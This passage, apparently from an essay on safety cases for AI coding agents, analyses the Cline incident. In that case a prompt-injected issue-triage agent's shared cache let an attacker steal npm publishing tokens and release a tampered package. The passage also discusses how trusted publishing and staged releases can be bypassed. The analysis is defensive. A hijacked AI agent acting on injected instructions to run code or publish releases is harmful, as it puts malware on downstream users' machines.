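Suppose a hijacking costs a maintainer $1,000 in lost time, and 4,000 people each spend $30 worth of time checking and cleaning their machines. The maintainer's account would show less than 1% of the $121,000 total. A survey of the agent's users would miss the rest, however large the sample, because most of the people harmed don't use the agent.

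An average could include these losses, but it would be even harder to estimate, because *m* might be ten for one project and several million for another. A limit on how many people one hijacking can harm would be more informative than either an average or a limit on each user's own loss. HSE has a similar limit for accidents that kill 50 or more.

Rizwan and Bargury disagreed about how serious the Cline incident was, partly because they judged different things. Rizwan called the impact on users low because the added software was harmless. Bargury thought the severity was the highest possible because the attacker could have published anything. A safety case should follow Bargury, since the next attacker may publish something harmful.

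### Sorting agents by what they can reach

The Cline attack was worthwhile without a rich or well-known target. The agent ran automatically and answered anyone who opened an issue, so it wasn't working for a particular person. The attempt on New Relic suggests that the attacker was looking for any project with a badly configured workflow. For developers' agents, the most exposed group has to be defined by access, because a list of important people would leave most of these agents out.

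But the permissions a project grants can be misleading too. Cline's agent looked fairly safe from its GitHub permissions because it couldn't change any code, but it was dangerous because it shared a cache with the release workflow. *GitInject* (2026), which tested injections in real build systems, found that the outcome depends on details such as the sandbox, the network rules, where the system stores credentials and what each token allows. The company that makes the model can't see all of these details.

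A developer can often see whether strangers can trigger its agent in a project and whether the agent can run commands there. A cautious developer could treat every agent with both features as high-risk until the project shows that the agent can't reach anything important. This would include many projects that hardly anyone uses. Several of the flaws that Wang and colleagues reported were in projects with fewer than five stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, while OpenAI's Codex project had 75,373. Stars don't measure installs, but npm's public download counts could help a developer decide which projects to check first.

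### Do review, signing and staged release stop the spread?

A developer might argue that harm to downstream users is mainly a problem for the software's release process, not for the agent's safety case. Human reviewers can reject a bad change, signatures can show where a package came from, and a staged release can reach a few people before everyone else. On this view, a hijacked agent would waste the maintainer's time but wouldn't harm anyone else with these controls in use.

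Code review protected Cline's source code. Rizwan reports that the company checked every change made to the main version during the exposure period and traced each one to a team member or a reviewed contribution. The npm package lacked this protection because anyone with the token could publish a version that no reviewer had seen.

Signing releases would have made the stolen token useless. Cline has since switched to trusted publishing, in which npm accepts releases only from the project's own GitHub workflow and attaches a signed record of how each one was made. According to a comment quoted by The Hacker News (2026), projects also have to disable their old tokens, and users should notice if the signed record suddenly disappears.

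However, the poisoned cache gave the attacker a way to run code inside the release workflow. If Cline had used trusted publishing but kept the shared cache, the attacker might still have been able to publish from that workflow with a valid record. Cline also stopped using the cache in workflows that handle publishing credentials, and that change may matter more than the signatures.

An attack in September 2026 shows the same weakness. Someone used a stolen maintainer account to change a project's release workflow and publish malware, which was the latest version for about 36 minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports that the release had a valid signed record because the project's own workflow had built it. A hijacked agent with permission to change the main code and the workflow could do the same, although no agent was hijacked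 in this case. Compulsory review by a second person might have stopped the September attack. Trusted publishing can also have its own flaws. Adebayo (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that one such flaw exposed more than 1,500 npm packages to attackers.

Cline published its nightly versions separately from its main ones, but this staged release didn't help because the same tokens worked for both. Khan recommended publishing the nightly versions under a different name, with credentials that can't access the main package.

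Users can add their own stage by waiting before they install anything new. A 24-hour wait would have protected people from the tampered Cline package, the Claude Code extension and the September malware, all of which were gone within half a day. But waiting delays urgent security fixes, and it works only if somebody else finds the problem in time. The malicious package named in the AGENTS.md file belonged to a campaign that went unnoticed for about two years.

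An agent's developer could reasonably give a project credit for these controls if it can confirm they are in place. The most useful evidence would be a test of whether an already hijacked agent can publish a release. Cline's agent would have failed that test, even though it had no permission to change code.
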